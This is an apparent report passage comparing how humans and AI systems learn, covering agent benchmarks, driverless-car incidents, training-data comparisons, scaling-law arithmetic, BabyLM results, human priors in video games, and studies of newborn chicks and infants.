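The Remote Labor Index, from the company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tests AI agents on complete projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. Human judges compare each agent's work with the freelancer's. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard when the index came out in late 2025, and by mid-2026 the figure was still below 5%, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. According to a commenter on Hong and colleagues' article, the work was below professional standard in about 46% of the failures, and the files were incomplete or malformed in another 36%. The mid-2026 figure predates GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, so today's models may well do better.

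These scores are much lower than Epoch's 65%, but they aren't directly comparable because Epoch gives partial credit and the index doesn't. Suppose a project has ten requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each. If the requirements were independent, the model would meet all ten only about 1.3% of the time (0.65¹⁰). With an 82% chance per requirement, it would meet them all about 14% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how a model can do most of a project well and still rarely complete it. It also suggests that the share of completed projects could rise quickly once models get most of the details right.

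Companies that use their own models seem to find something similar. The commentator Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that popular forecasts greatly overstate how long a task models can do in practice. Naam compares METR-style estimates with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated task length is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because the estimates were converted from scores on Epoch's general index rather than measured by METR, and the tasks differ. But the direction of the gap agrees with METR's own warning about messy work.

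### Why notes are not lasting improvement

A new employee may need three rounds of corrections on their first chart and none by their tenth. The employee has learned to see charts differently, not just collected a list of rules, and no longer has to think about most of the earlier corrections.

In-context learning can't change a model in this way. When the model starts a new job, it is the same as before, but with some notes or old work in its context. These work well for facts and procedures, such as where a company keeps its files or which cell to click in one of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but less well for judgment that nobody has put into words.

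Fable 5.1's cluttered chart illustrates this. The model had plenty of examples of Epoch's style in its input, but it didn't see in them what an experienced designer would. It isn't clear that a longer memory would have helped. Hong and colleagues list picking up patterns from examples among the things models did worse.

Notes can also preserve mistakes. If Astra had recorded its supposed finding about the 22% of runs that returned no answer, a later run could have taken it as established and built another experiment on it. People also carry false beliefs from job to job, but a colleague's objection can change how a person approaches all later work. A model that relies on notes has to recognize each time that an old correction applies.

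To measure learning on the job, one could give an agent a sequence of related tasks over several weeks, and give the same sequence to a copy that loses its memory after every task. The difference in their performance would show how much the first had learned, and new employees could do the same tasks for comparison. A model could have a 27-hour horizon and do well on Epoch's test without getting better at a job over a month, because the horizon measures success on single tasks, and Epoch gave each model only one attempt and no corrections.

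### Waymo and the closed freeway

Driverless cars can still handle rare situations badly despite enormous driving experience. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from running driverless cars on freeways. Several of its cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the United States for the second time in 2026.

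Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Most miles are ordinary, so the average mainly measures skill at familiar driving, where steady attention matters a lot. A car can be far safer than a person on average and still respond badly to a scene it seldom meets.

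Most people have never seen a patrol car hold back freeway traffic either, but they would probably understand what the officers wanted, because they know about police, roadworks and other people's intentions. Some people do drive into closures, and without knowing how often, we can't say how much worse Waymo's cars are. People and the cars differ more clearly in how they learn from the mistake. If an officer turns a driver back, the driver will probably remember it the next day, whereas Waymo's cars presumably need engineers to change the software. The engineers can then give the fix to every car, though.

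Manual work is also harder to learn because it involves physical contact. A program can make a thousand attempts at once on copies of the same code, but a kitchen robot has to practice in real time and can't undo a mistake such as breaking a glass. Written instructions also leave out most of the sensations and adjustments involved in gripping a wet plate.

### What the hard cases share

| Work | Feedback | Automatic check? | Lasting memory | Leading models' results |
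|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 games | Immediate | Yes | Not needed | Fewer moves than the median person on most levels |
| METR's coding and optimization tasks | Quick | Yes | Not needed | Usually match or beat skilled people |
| Slay the Spire, hardest setting | Final result comes late, and luck blurs it | Yes | Helps between runs | 20% of runs won, against 85% for top players |
| Inventing a training technique | Slow and expensive | Yes | Helps over a long project | 15% of the known technique's gains |
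| Epoch AI's design and research work | Usually waits for a colleague | No | Needed to learn house standards | Below the employee standard |
| Closed freeway | Little warning before a mistake | No | Needed to avoid a repeat | Several cars entered the closure |

Quick feedback predicts where machines succeed at learning new work better than an automatic check does. Slay the Spire has a perfect automatic check of whether the player won, but the result comes at the end of a long run and doesn't show which decision mattered. Experiments on new training techniques have a similar problem and also cost money. Lasting memory matters most when a worker has to learn one employer's preferences, which general training can't supply in advance.

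These conditions make learning harder for people too. An Epoch designer also has to wait for colleagues' opinions, and a researcher can spend months on an idea before learning it was bad. People cope partly because they can often tell that something is wrong before anyone corrects them. The designer sees that a chart is cluttered, and the driver realizes that the patrol cars are there for a reason. Such judgments replace the missing check and depend on what the person knew before the task began.

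## How much data does a person learn from, compared with a machine?

A frontier language model trains on between 50,000 and a million times as much language as a person encounters by adulthood. The ratio is much smaller if we also count what people see, and by one measure people take in more data than the model.

### Counting words

Dwarkesh Patel assumes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to roughly 200 million words over 18 years, or about 105,000 hours. Patel estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A token is a piece of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one, so we can count each token as a word here.

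Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times a person's total of 200 million, and 200 trillion is a million times that total. Companies rarely publish how much data they train their best models on, but Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens, or 180,000 times a person's total.

Feng and Frank (2026) estimate in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* that a child receives 10 to 100 million words during early development. By the age of five, children have heard about 50 million words and process grammar much as adults do, according to Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*.

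Some of the extra data goes toward breadth, since a frontier model learns far more facts than any one person knows, and in dozens of languages. Nobody has established how much text a model would need to learn only what a typical adult knows.

### Learning to drive

Patel says a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 600 miles. Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026, which is 450,000 times as far as the teenager. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software, or 17 million times as far.

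The teenager has also spent 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. If all of that counts as training, it comes to about 93,000 waking hours. At the same average speed, Waymo's miles took 9 million hours, about 100 times as long, and Tesla's took over 300 million, about 3,600 times as long. Patel estimates the gap at 1,000 to 10,000 times or more, even with the 16 years included. Tesla's figure fits that estimate, but Waymo's fits only if we add the billions of miles it has driven in simulation.

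Mileage isn't a very good measure of how much data the cars needed to learn to drive. Waymo's driverless miles come from cars that could already drive, and the company has no reason to train on all of them. The results also differ, since 20 hours of practice produces a beginner, while Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Still, no company has produced a driverless car by giving a system 16 years of general experience and then 20 hours on the road. The teenager's earlier life may well explain why they learn to drive so quickly, but engineers don't yet know how to make similar experience help a machine as much. Similarly, Patel notes that a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while robots still can't do complex, open-ended work by themselves, even with millions of hours of recorded demonstrations.

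### Do the senses supply the missing data?

Children see, hear and touch things all day, so they may get as much data as a language model. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated the visual data a four-year-old has received by multiplying two million optic nerve fibers by 10 bytes a second each and by the 16,000 hours the child has been awake. The result is about 1.15 × 10^15 bytes, nearly 60 times as much as a training text of 10 trillion tokens at two bytes each.

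The rate per fiber is probably too high. In 2006, neuroscientists who had recorded from guinea-pig retinas estimated that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. This works out at 10 bits per fiber, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The second eye sees mostly the same scene and might add a fifth. A 12-year-old who has been awake for 200 million seconds would then have received

12 million × 200 million = 2.4 × 10^15 bits

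through the eyes. A text of 40 trillion tokens at 16 bits each contains 6.4 × 10^14 bits, so the child is still ahead by a factor of about four. Compressing the text to its information content, at perhaps 4 bits per token, raises the factor to 15, but that is unfair unless one compresses the visual data in the same way.

Counting in tokens gives the opposite result. Patel estimates that a person takes in a total of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens of sensory input by adulthood. A total of 100 billion is a hundredth of the data used to train a model on 10 trillion tokens, and 10 billion is a ten-thousandth of the data used to train one on 100 trillion.

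The two counts disagree because they treat repetition differently. Patel's 100 billion tokens, spread over 18 years of waking life, come to about 260 a second. Gwern Branwen (2026), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, notes that a picture's content usually takes a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, so Patel's count allows for roughly one new picture every second or every few seconds. At 16 bits per token, this is about 4,000 bits a second, compared with 12 million from the eyes. Most of the difference is detail that hardly changes from one moment to the next. Someone looking at a computer screen, for example, receives an enormous number of bits but very little new information. The token count seems more accurate for learning about the world in general, though the repeated detail might help a baby learn to see and move.

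Blind people provide a more direct test. By common estimates, vision accounts for over 99% of the data that reaches the brain from the senses, so a person blind from birth receives less than a hundredth of what a sighted person does. Blind people nonetheless have normal general intelligence, which would be far lower if it depended on the amount of sensory data. Branwen says that blind and deaf people do worse on language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Deafblind people lack nearly all of the sensory data included in the bit counts, and they too can have normal general intelligence. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, earned a degree from Radcliffe College.

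This is good evidence against the claim that people learn quickly because they receive so many bits. It doesn't show that a learner could do without the physical world, because blind and deafblind people still touch things, move around and find out in other ways what their actions do. Patel also argues that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words and are just as intelligent. That argument is less certain, since a deaf child in a signing family may get about as much language as a hearing child.

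Children can also choose what to learn about, whereas a model in pretraining cannot choose its text. In theory, always picking the most informative example could reduce the data a learner needs by enough to explain the whole gap. Branwen doubts that children choose examples this way, because they will watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game largely at random.

### Would a bigger network need less data?

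The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, while Patel estimates that current frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, the brain is about 20 times larger. Larger networks learn more from each token, so the brain's size might explain why people need less data than models do.

Researchers at DeepMind measured how size and data trade off in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced a model called Chinchilla. They fitted this formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

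*L* = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

*L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants estimated from the runs. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite network, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data.

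Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation can afford 1% more parameters by giving up about 1% of the data. This lowers the second term by α% and raises the third by β%. At the best split, the two changes cancel out:

α × (*A* ÷ *N*^α) = β × (*B* ÷ *D*^β)

The penalty for finite size is therefore β/α times the penalty for finite data, and together they come to (1 + β/α) × (*B* ÷ *D*^β). Now suppose the network becomes infinitely large. Its size penalty drops to zero, so the data penalty can grow by a factor of (1 + β/α) before the loss is back where it was. If *D*′ is the smaller amount of data that produces this penalty, then

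*D* ÷ *D*′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

| Fit | α | β | Data needed falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original constants | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, corrected | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, different text | 0.3527 | 0.3527 | 7.1 |

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues made the correction in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart by reading the position and color of each dot, and found that the original formula did not fit them well. The program that estimated the constants had stopped too early. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) used a different collection of web text and assumed that α and β were equal, but the factor is the same. Changing either of the corrected exponents by two standard errors keeps the factor between about 6 and 8.5.

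So if size were the whole explanation, an infinitely large version of a model trained on 36 trillion tokens would still need about 5 trillion to match it, or 25,000 times what a person gets. An infinitely large network trained on a person's 200 million words would predict text only as well as an ordinary network with about 55 million parameters trained on 1.4 billion tokens. That ordinary network would be smaller than any model in the original experiments.

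The factor of seven applies to networks that split their computation optimally between size and data, but many networks are much smaller relative to their data. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, an infinitely large network could match it with a thirty-third of the data. This may matter for driverless cars, because the network has to run on a computer inside the car, and a small network needs more driving data to reach the same standard. The version of Tesla's computer now on the road has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. But a factor of 33 is still tiny compared with the gap in language data between people and machines.

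All of this extrapolates the formula far beyond the evidence. The original runs used 5 to 500 billion tokens and networks of 70 million to just over 16 billion parameters. A network the size of a brain with a person's language data would have 500,000 parameters per token. The formula fits worst for the runs closest to that ratio, which had more than 2.5 parameters per token. Their losses were up to 70% higher than those of other runs with similar computation. Besiroglu and colleagues could not identify why, and left these runs out of their main fit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the formula predicts poorly, and that its predictions get worse the further a run is from those used to fit it.

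The formula also describes networks trained in the usual way. A different training method could have different constants, and a larger β in particular would greatly change the result.

### Branwen's proposal for very large networks

Branwen thinks the usual way of training is the problem. A network trained on a huge amount of text quickly learns to predict most of it from memorized facts and statistical shortcuts, so it never has to learn the underlying rules. Branwen suggests that people avoid this because their brains are extremely large for the amount of data they get and keep changing as they learn, which makes people forget most details but generalize well.

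The proposal is to build a network with more than 10 trillion parameters, and perhaps more than 100 trillion, and train it on only about 100 million words. Developers would choose text that is as varied as possible and remove anything repetitive. They would also repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. A high rate makes changes large enough to move the network away from solutions that depend on memorized detail, and a low rate then lets it settle into a better one. Branwen calls this "catapulting".

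Some of the support comes from an effect called grokking. In the original experiment, a small network practiced simple arithmetic until it had memorized every training example, but it got nearly all new ones wrong. When the researchers kept training it for much longer, it sometimes began to get new ones right, because it had replaced its memorized answers with a general method. Regularization, which discourages memorizing, made this more likely.

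Branwen suggests testing the idea on arithmetic first. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems and look for a training schedule that makes errors on them fall faster as networks grow, even if the network does worse on easy problems for a while. They would then examine the network's weights to see whether it had learned a real arithmetic procedure.

Branwen presents this as speculation, and knows of essentially no research on language models of this size. Grokking is well established only in small networks on simple problems, and a network could go a long time without generalizing before anyone knew whether it ever would. A little evidence from small models supports the idea. Feng and Frank tried different settings for training on 100,000 to 1.6 million words, and in most cases stronger regularization and longer training worked best. But their networks had fewer than 100 million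 parameters, so their results are very weak evidence about a network a million times larger.

If the proposal worked, it could explain much of the human advantage without assuming that evolution supplied detailed knowledge. It would not explain why brains learn this way, though evolution is the obvious candidate.

### What models learn from a child's share of words

Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train the best language model they can on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the 2026 round, which adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese together.

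The best-known test in the challenge, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Bazin and colleagues report that the best model, GPT-BERT, reached 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people score close to 90%, and the combined judgment of 20 people scores 96%.

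These models had advantages that children don't. They usually trained on the same text several times, and early rounds set no limit on the number of passes. One-third of the winning GPT-BERT model's training text was also synthetic, written by a larger language model that had learned from far more than 100 million words.

Since 2025 the rules have limited models to the equivalent of ten passes. That year, the winner of the 100-million-word track averaged 58.4 on a set of language tasks, below the 63.0 that the organizers got from a version of the 2024 winner (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, 2025). In early May, the best scores on the 2026 leaderboard were 80.75% for English, 81.7% for Dutch and 78.6% for Chinese, each on a grammar test in that language. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives these figures and also describes a French model that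 scored 86% on a test for Quebec French. Because the tests differ, the scores don't show which model learned more.

Small models do much worse on constructions that are rare in everyday speech. To turn "the boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is", not the first. Children learn to do this, but models trained on up to 50 million words score barely above chance on tests of question formation, and increasing the training data from 10 million words to 50 million doesn't help. Bazin and colleagues conclude that results from such models don't settle whether grammar can be learned without inborn knowledge of language.

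In-context learning also seems to need more text than a person ever encounters. The BabyLM organizers considered replacing tests that require extra training with tests that only prompt the model, but concluded that the models had too little training data to develop robust in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the parts of a network that support in-context learning formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, 12 to 25 times a person's total by adulthood. A standard model trained on only as much language as a person encounters would therefore have less knowledge than today's models and would probably also adapt slowly to anything new.

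Adding images to the training data hasn't helped much so far. No entry to BabyLM's combined text-and-image track beat the organizers' own models in 2024. The only entry in 2025 scored 26.7 on visual tasks, while the organizers' models scored 49 or more. The organizers suspect that the form in which they supplied the images held entrants back, so these results are weak evidence about how seeing affects a child's learning.

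Head cameras give a closer record of what individual children hear. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) used transcripts of recordings from 20 English-speaking families with children aged 6 to 36 months. A small version of GPT-2 trained on all 2.8 million tokens scored 67% on a grammar test with simple words, while models trained on a single family's transcripts averaged 55%. The model trained on all the transcripts scored 50% on everyday world knowledge, the same as guessing.

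In a later study with 4.7 million words, Feng and Frank trained a separate neural network on 100,000 words from each of 16 children's homes. Every network predicted speech from its own child's home better than speech from the other homes. About 95% of this advantage came from words missing from the network's training data, such as names and household terms more common in the other homes. A simple program that counted sequences of up to five words produced nearly the same pattern of similarity between homes, with a correlation of 0.91. At this scale, the networks seem to learn mostly which words occur together.

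The comparison with a child is unfair because the recordings capture only part of what each child hears, and a transcript leaves out what the child sees, such as a cup that a parent is pointing at. But models in BabyLM's larger track can train on twice as many words as a five-year-old has heard, and they still don't have a five-year-old's grammar.

### What does the next skill cost?

If pretraining is treated as the equivalent of evolution and childhood, the fair comparison is between the additional data a model and a person need to learn each new skill. Patel argues that the model still needs more. Companies that supply training data advertise for specialists to convert old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. For each skill, hundreds of experts produce examples, write scoring guides and explain their reasoning. AI developers spend billions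 of dollars a year on this work.

Reinforcement learning adds to the total through repeated attempts at each task. A million tasks with a thousand attempts each would be a billion attempts. A person making one attempt every two seconds while awake would not finish them in 80 years.

In-context learning needs no experts and no extra training. A trained model can often pick up a new notation from one example, and it can use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the documentation. By that standard, models already learn some new things about as quickly as people, or faster.

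Both observations are correct, but they concern different kinds of skill. A notation or an interface has explicit rules that fit in the model's input, and most of what the model needs to apply them is already in its weights. The experts supply judgment that is hard to write down, such as what makes a securities filing good enough to submit. Examples in the input don't always convey that judgment, as Claude Fable 5.1's cluttered chart for Epoch AI showed.

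Patel's comparison also makes people look like somewhat faster learners than they are. An educated person can pick up a second programming language without much teaching, but the lawyers who write those examples needed years of study and practice. And developers may spend more than a model needs. Because they can sell a trained skill to millions of customers, it may be worth paying hundreds of experts to make the model a little more reliable, even if ten would have been enough to bring it to the level of a competent beginner.

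Researchers could settle this by choosing a skill that neither a model nor a group of educated people had practiced, giving both the same examples and corrections, and recording how many each needed to reach the same standard. Repeating the test with successive models would show whether newer models need fewer examples and corrections to learn a new skill. Researchers can't tell this from spending on data, because developers may be using any savings to teach models more skills.

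## What do people already know when they meet a new task?

People take more than ten times as long to finish a simple video game when its pictures give them no clue about what anything is. They rely on what they already know, and a program that starts with similar assumptions can learn new games about as quickly as people do. It is harder to find out how much of this knowledge is inborn. Some of the best evidence comes from chicks, because researchers can control everything a chick sees from the moment it hatches.

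### Hiding the clues in a video game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a game in which a character climbs ladders and jumps between platforms to fetch a key and open a door. Spikes and an angry pink creature kill the character on contact. The researchers told players to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but didn't explain the goal. They then changed how the game looked but not its layout or rules, and had a different group of 120 people play each version.

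| Version | What changed | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Meaning hidden | Plain colored blocks replaced objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Meaning reversed | Coins and ice cream replaced the dangers, and fire replaced the ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Objects hidden | Plain blocks again, with decoy blocks covering the rest of the platforms | 7.7 | 20.2 |
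| Usable surfaces hidden | Textures resembling platforms and ladders filled the empty space | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Similarity hidden | The same textures, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| All of these clues hidden | Players couldn't tell objects, surfaces and empty space apart | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were shown as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Players of the original game could guess the goal before trying anything because they knew what keys are for.

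Dubey and colleagues conclude that general assumptions, such as that things that stand out are worth investigating, matter even more than specific knowledge about keys and spikes. The times support this less clearly than they seem to. The version with hidden objects also hid their meaning, which alone added 2.5 minutes, so the decoys added only 3.4. By the same reasoning, making every platform look different added 2.9 minutes, the same as hiding the usable surfaces, so all four kinds of knowledge seem to help by similar amounts.

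If these four effects added up, hiding all the clues would have raised the time to 13.5 minutes. It rose to 20, so players can probably use one kind of clue to make up for the loss of another. Many players quit before finishing, even though the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, so 20 minutes may be too low. Without the clues, players moved almost at random, and many reported that they could finish only by memorizing the game.

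The new pictures might simply have been harder to see, so the researchers also tested a reinforcement learning agent. It played smaller versions of the game because the full one was too hard for it. Hiding the meaning, the objects or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to the agent, which had started with no knowledge of things like ladders. But it needed nearly twice as many moves when similar things looked different. Its engineers had given it one prior by using a convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns all over a picture and so treats similar-looking things alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute the extra moves to this design.

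People still learned much faster than the agent after losing the visual clues. In a simpler game, people finished in just under a minute with about 3,000 inputs, while the agent took about 4 million. At the human rate, 20 minutes of play is roughly 60,000 inputs, less than a sixtieth of the agent's total for the simpler game. The players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. Turning the picture on its side or reversing the arrow keys raised the time to about 3 minutes. They may also have learned more from each attempt, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of their remaining knowledge.

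Strong assumptions can also make people do worse. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did, because it found hidden prizes.

### Building human assumptions into a program

If people learn quickly because of their priors, a program with the same priors should learn quickly too. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a program called EMPA. EMPA is built on the assumption that a game contains several kinds of objects, some of which move by themselves or chase others. It is also built on the assumptions that objects affect each other only on contact, for instance by pushing or destroying, and that the game ends when no objects of a certain kind are left.

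EMPA considers possible rulebooks of this form and updates their probabilities as it plays:

*p*(rulebook | what happened) ∝ *p*(what happened | rulebook) × *p*(rulebook)

All rulebooks start out equally probable, so EMPA's prior knowledge lies in which rulebooks it can represent. With ten kinds of objects, there are more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible rulebooks. That is about 2^125, so 125 yes-or-no observations could identify the right one if each ruled out half of those remaining. To get useful observations, EMPA brings together objects that it hasn't yet seen touch. It then uses the most probable rulebook to simulate the results of different moves and choose a plan.

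The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, drawn as plain colored blocks. They measured learning efficiency as the share of levels a player finished times the number of levels finished per move. EMPA learned more efficiently than people on about two-thirds of the games. On 79 games, its efficiency was between a tenth and ten times that of people. A standard deep-learning program, DDQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 moves, while DDQN took 250,000 moves to solve two.

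The test was easier for EMPA in two ways. It received a list of objects and their positions, so it didn't have to find them in a picture. The researchers also wrote its rulebooks in the same language as the games, so a good description of a game was nearly always available to it. But when the researchers made EMPA explore at random, it failed about as often as DDQN, so knowing about objects wasn't enough by itself.

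The experiment shows that human-like assumptions are enough for fast learning in simple games. It can't show where people get those assumptions, because programmers built them into EMPA. Tsividis and colleagues describe people's assumptions as products of evolution, development and culture, and leave open how much each contributes.

### Learning without human assumptions

A program can also learn quickly by working out how a game works. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) describes one that learns a model of the game from its own play. The model predicts what each move will lead to and how much reward will follow. Before it moves, the program tries out sequences of moves in the model, so it learns much more from each real move. It exceeded the human average on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play on each.

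It did badly in games where rewards were rare, because a program that has hardly ever received a reward can't predict which plans will earn one. Human assumptions help most in such games. Dubey and colleagues' game gave no reward until the player opened the door, but people could see from the start that the key was worth fetching.

Dreamer, a series of programs that also learn a model of their environment, can learn difficult tasks but may need a lot of experience to do so. The version in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a specially arranged series of lessons. It took up to 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at 20 steps a second. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes, but they have already practiced the game.

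Dreamer 4 applies the same idea at a larger scale, with 2 billion parameters. It learns a model of Minecraft from recorded play and then practices entirely inside that model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that it was the first agent to obtain diamonds without playing the real game during training, and that it did much better than an earlier OpenAI agent with a hundredth of the data. However, the recordings came from human players, so Dreamer 4 could pick up some of their knowledge about what to do. The researchers also trained networks only to imitate the recorded play, and one that started with Dreamer 4's model of the game did better than one that started with random weights. A prior that a machine has learned can therefore help in much the same way as one that a programmer supplies.

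### What chicks expect before they have seen it

Chicks can walk on their first day, and researchers can hatch them in the dark. They also imprint, which means they become attached to an object they see early in life and try to stay near it. So when the object disappears, researchers can tell where a chick expects it to be from where the chick waits.

In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) used this to study object permanence, the expectation that things continue to exist when out of sight. Eight chicks spent their first four days with a single virtual object that never went behind anything. In the tests, the object moved behind one of two screens, and all eight chicks spent more time near that screen. Seven also passed a harder test, in which a screen covered the object and then appeared to carry it to one side.

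In the second experiment, four chicks grew up watching an object that always went behind one screen and came out from behind another. They saw this thousands of times and never saw the object reappear normally. A chick that learned from these events would have waited at the opposite screen. All four waited at the screen where the object had disappeared, just like four other chicks that grew up with normal events.

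This is strong evidence that chicks don't learn object permanence by watching things disappear and come back. Each group had only four chicks, but every chick individually showed the effect over many trials. Experience still matters, since earlier studies found that chicks raised with objects that visibly jump from place to place develop impaired object permanence.

### Can a network learn what a chick learns?

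Recognizing an object from a new angle is different, because networks can learn it from roughly what a chick sees. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, used data from 35 chicks that spent a week with one object turning back and forth through 60 degrees. The chicks then chose between that object, shown from 12 ranges of angles, and an unfamiliar one. They recognized their own object from both the old range and the 11 new ones.

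The researchers built a virtual copy of the chamber, recorded 10,000 pictures from an agent moving around in it, and trained networks on these alone. Five training methods produced scores between 68.5% and 82.6% (guessing would score 50%). Some of this accuracy came from the networks' design, since an untrained 34-layer network already scored 76.1%. But training raised a four-layer network's score from 52.5% to 77.2%. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, also matched the chicks' performance with vision transformers, which have no built-in assumptions about how pictures are laid out in space.

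One object is enough because a moving animal sees so many different views of it. A newborn that takes in ten views a second and sleeps half the day gets about 430,000 views on its first day. The networks never got more than 80,000. On this task, networks don't seem to need more data than chicks do, although they need vastly more than people do to learn language.

The researchers usually scored the networks by training a small classifier on labeled views of both objects. This gave the networks an advantage over the chicks, which had no labels and had never seen the second object. But the networks still did better than chance when the labels came from just one range of angles, and most passed a test that used no labels.

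The networks also learned passively from pictures collected by someone else. Artificial chicks that had to act for themselves did much worse. In Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, 87% of the real chicks recognized their object from new angles, but only 5% of the artificial ones did. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* tested recognition against new backgrounds, and all of the real chicks succeeded but none of the artificial ones did. The failures in Pak and colleagues' study may have had as much to do with motivation as with vision. Their agents earned rewards for seeing new things, which seems a poor substitute for wanting to stay near a familiar object. Each agent also processed what it saw with a network of only two layers.

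Eyes and bodies can also act as priors, because they determine what data a learner gets. *Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025) found that transformers trained on chick-like views learned to group new objects by shape instead of color. They failed when the researchers shuffled the pictures, and mostly became only partly sensitive to shape when the agent collecting the views kept its head still. The transformers also needed training pictures with altered colors. In tests with video from head cameras worn by people, a filter that roughly imitated the human retina, with color in the center and gray around it, could replace those color changes. An animal that inherits such an eye and a tendency to look around may not need to inherit any knowledge of shape.

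Some learning may take place before birth. Before the eyes open, the retina produces waves of activity that travel in connected patches, rather like objects. Wood and colleagues suggest that these waves teach the brain to expect continuous objects, and that the brain then largely stops revising this expectation. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2026) reports that when transformers were trained on simulated waves, their early layers became sensitive to edges and their later layers to shapes, as in newborn brains. It doesn't report that the transformers learned object permanence. If Wood and colleagues are right, though, chicks learn object permanence from data that their own genes help to produce, so this knowledge is both learned and inherited.

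### Core knowledge in infants

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that people start life with more than a general ability to learn. In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2023) proposes six early systems of "core knowledge", which deal with objects, places, number, geometric forms, agents and social partners. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 assumed that every player would already know about several of these.

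Much of the evidence comes from how long infants look at things, on the assumption that they look longer at events that surprise them. Infants don't search for hidden objects until they are 8 or 9 months old, so Jean Piaget concluded that object permanence develops at that age. Studies of looking and simpler kinds of reaching have since found signs of it within the first few months. According to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, infants also expect objects to be solid and agents to pursue their goals efficiently.

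The evidence about number comes from even earlier in life. *A cross-cultural investigation of people's intuitive beliefs about the origins of cognition* describes research in which infants a few hours old preferred to look at groups of objects that matched the number of sounds they heard. In *Innate responses to numerousness reveal neural activation in different brain regions*, Lorenzi, Perrino and colleagues (2024) found that newly hatched chicks that had never seen anything could tell two quantities of dots apart when one was three times the other. The size and spacing of the dots varied at random, so the chicks couldn't have relied on those.

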